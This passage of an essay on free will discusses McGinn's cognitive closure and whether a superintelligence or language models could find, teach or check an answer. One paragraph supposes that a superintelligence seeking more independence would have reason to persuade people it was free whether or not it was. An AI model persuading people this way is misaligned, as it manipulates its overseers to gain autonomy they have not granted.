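Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry, in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), accuse McGinn of confusing a true theory that we cannot represent in any form with one that we can state and use but that will never feel as if it makes sense. They think his arguments show at most that the true theory is of the second kind, and that even this is doubtful for free will. Physicists, for example, can write down quantum mechanics and use it to make extremely accurate predictions, although many of them say they cannot picture what it describes. Perhaps compatibilism is also true, even if part of us will always feel that a determined choice is not really free.

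### What closure would mean for machines

Even if McGinn were right, we might still be able to say who is free. His theory concerns *how* free will is possible, and he believes that people have it. Doctors knew for decades that aspirin relieved pain before anyone discovered how.

But this helps less with machines than with people. If we know that people are free without knowing what makes them free, we can assume the same of other people because they are built like us. A superintelligence on silicon chips might or might not have whatever makes people free, and we might not be able to tell from its behaviour. The argument from disagreement is therefore strongest when it is about machines.

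Even if we could not settle what free will requires, we would still know that a thermostat is not free. We could also draw conditional conclusions. If freedom requires undetermined choices, a deterministic program does not have it. If freedom requires only an ability to recognise reasons and act on them, we can test the program for that ability. We would not know which of these requirements is correct.

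### Finding an answer, understanding it and checking it

People who say a question is beyond us may mean that we could not *find* the answer, that we could not *understand* it if told, or that we could not *check* whether an answer we were given was true. A superintelligence would help more with some of these than with others.

Greater intelligence would help most with finding mistakes and distinctions that people have missed. Van Inwagen believes that one of two arguments contains a mistake that he cannot locate. Just as McKay and Johnson found the coin-toss counterexample, a mind that could examine millions of possible objections might quickly find this mistake. The history of the subject gives no reason to think that people have already considered every important distinction.

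A superintelligence might also help us understand the answer, since good teachers can get people to grasp ideas they would never have reached alone. Teenagers now learn the modern concept of a limit at school, though no ancient mathematician had it. A superintelligence could introduce new concepts one at a time, with examples, and adjust its lessons to what each student found hard. This would fail if the answer had no short version, because a person might follow each of ten million steps without seeing why the conclusion was true. And if McGinn is right that the answer requires a concept we cannot form, no teacher could give us that concept.

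In some subjects, people can check an answer without understanding it. Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical proofs so precisely that a small program can confirm that every step follows from the earlier ones. Mathematicians who trust that program can accept a proof that none of them has followed. AI systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof have written proofs that passed this check. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, which is usually far easier than finding the proof.

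A philosopher could put the Consequence Argument into Lean too. If van Inwagen's original rule were entered as an assumption, the program would verify that the conclusion follows, even though the rule is false, because it checks only whether conclusions follow from their assumptions. A compatibilist could define an agent as able to do whatever she would do if she chose to, and the program would verify that this ability can exist in a deterministic world. The two results do not contradict each other, because they use different notions of ability. No program of this kind can determine which notion matters when we decide whether to blame someone.

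We can check a scientific theory we do not understand by testing its predictions. This would work for part of the problem of free will. If a superintelligence said that chance events in a certain group of neurons determine the outcome of hard decisions, neuroscientists could look for those events. But two people who disagree about whether a thief deserves to suffer may predict the same events, in which case testing their predictions could not settle the disagreement.

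If the machine had been right about everything we could check, that would be some reason to take its word on things we could not, as most of us take the word of physicists. But a good record in mathematics and physics is weak evidence of good judgement about what anyone deserves, especially if Bostrom is right that a mind can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal. The machine would also have an interest in some of the answers. Suppose people would give it more independence if they thought it was free. Bostrom's reasoning about means and ends implies that it would then have a reason to persuade them that it was free, whether or not it was.

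Asking several superintelligences would help, provided that their developers had built them separately. Their agreement would be more impressive if they had little in common, since systems that learned from the same books might agree only because of the books. Disagreement might be the most informative result. Suppose that two of them found no mistake in each other's reasoning, made the same predictions about every brain and every machine, and still differed about whether anyone deserves blame. Human stupidity could not explain that difference, and we would have good evidence that people, too, disagree about what anyone deserves because they care about different things.

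### What language models say about free will

AI systems can already give fluent answers when asked whether they have free will, but these answers are poor evidence because the systems have learned from text in which people argue for every position on the subject. Developers also train their models to talk about themselves in particular ways, so a model may deny having free will because its developers rewarded that denial. A model that claims to have free will may be imitating science fiction.

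An experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser shows how easily training can produce a philosophical view. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), they further trained GPT-3, an early language model that is now far out of date, on Dennett's writings. They put ten questions to Dennett and to the model, including one about whether human beings have free will and what kinds of freedom are worth having. Then they asked 25 experts on his work to tell his real answer to each question from four of the model's. The experts were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Training on a different philosopher's books would presumably have produced a different opinion about free will.

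A model's report about itself must also depend on how the model actually makes decisions to be worth anything. Song, Hu and Mahowald found no sign that the models they tested had special access even to their own knowledge of grammar. Binder and colleagues did find some self-knowledge, but only about simple features of the models' behaviour and after special training. Neither result gives us a reason to trust a model's account of whether its choices are up to it.

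It would be more telling if a model's answers stayed the same when they should. Researchers could ask it about Jeremy Hall, Bill and the general question of responsibility in a deterministic universe, and see whether it contradicted itself as people do. They could also change irrelevant details, such as Bill's name, and check whether its verdict changed. A model that passed these tests would have something closer to a settled view than most of the participants in Nichols and Knobe's experiments. It might still have got that view from its training, but people get many of their views from their education.

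Arguments are easier to assess than opinions, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who or what produced it. Anyone can work through the example of Alice's coin and see that van Inwagen's original rule fails, and the example would still refute the rule if a language model had come up with it.
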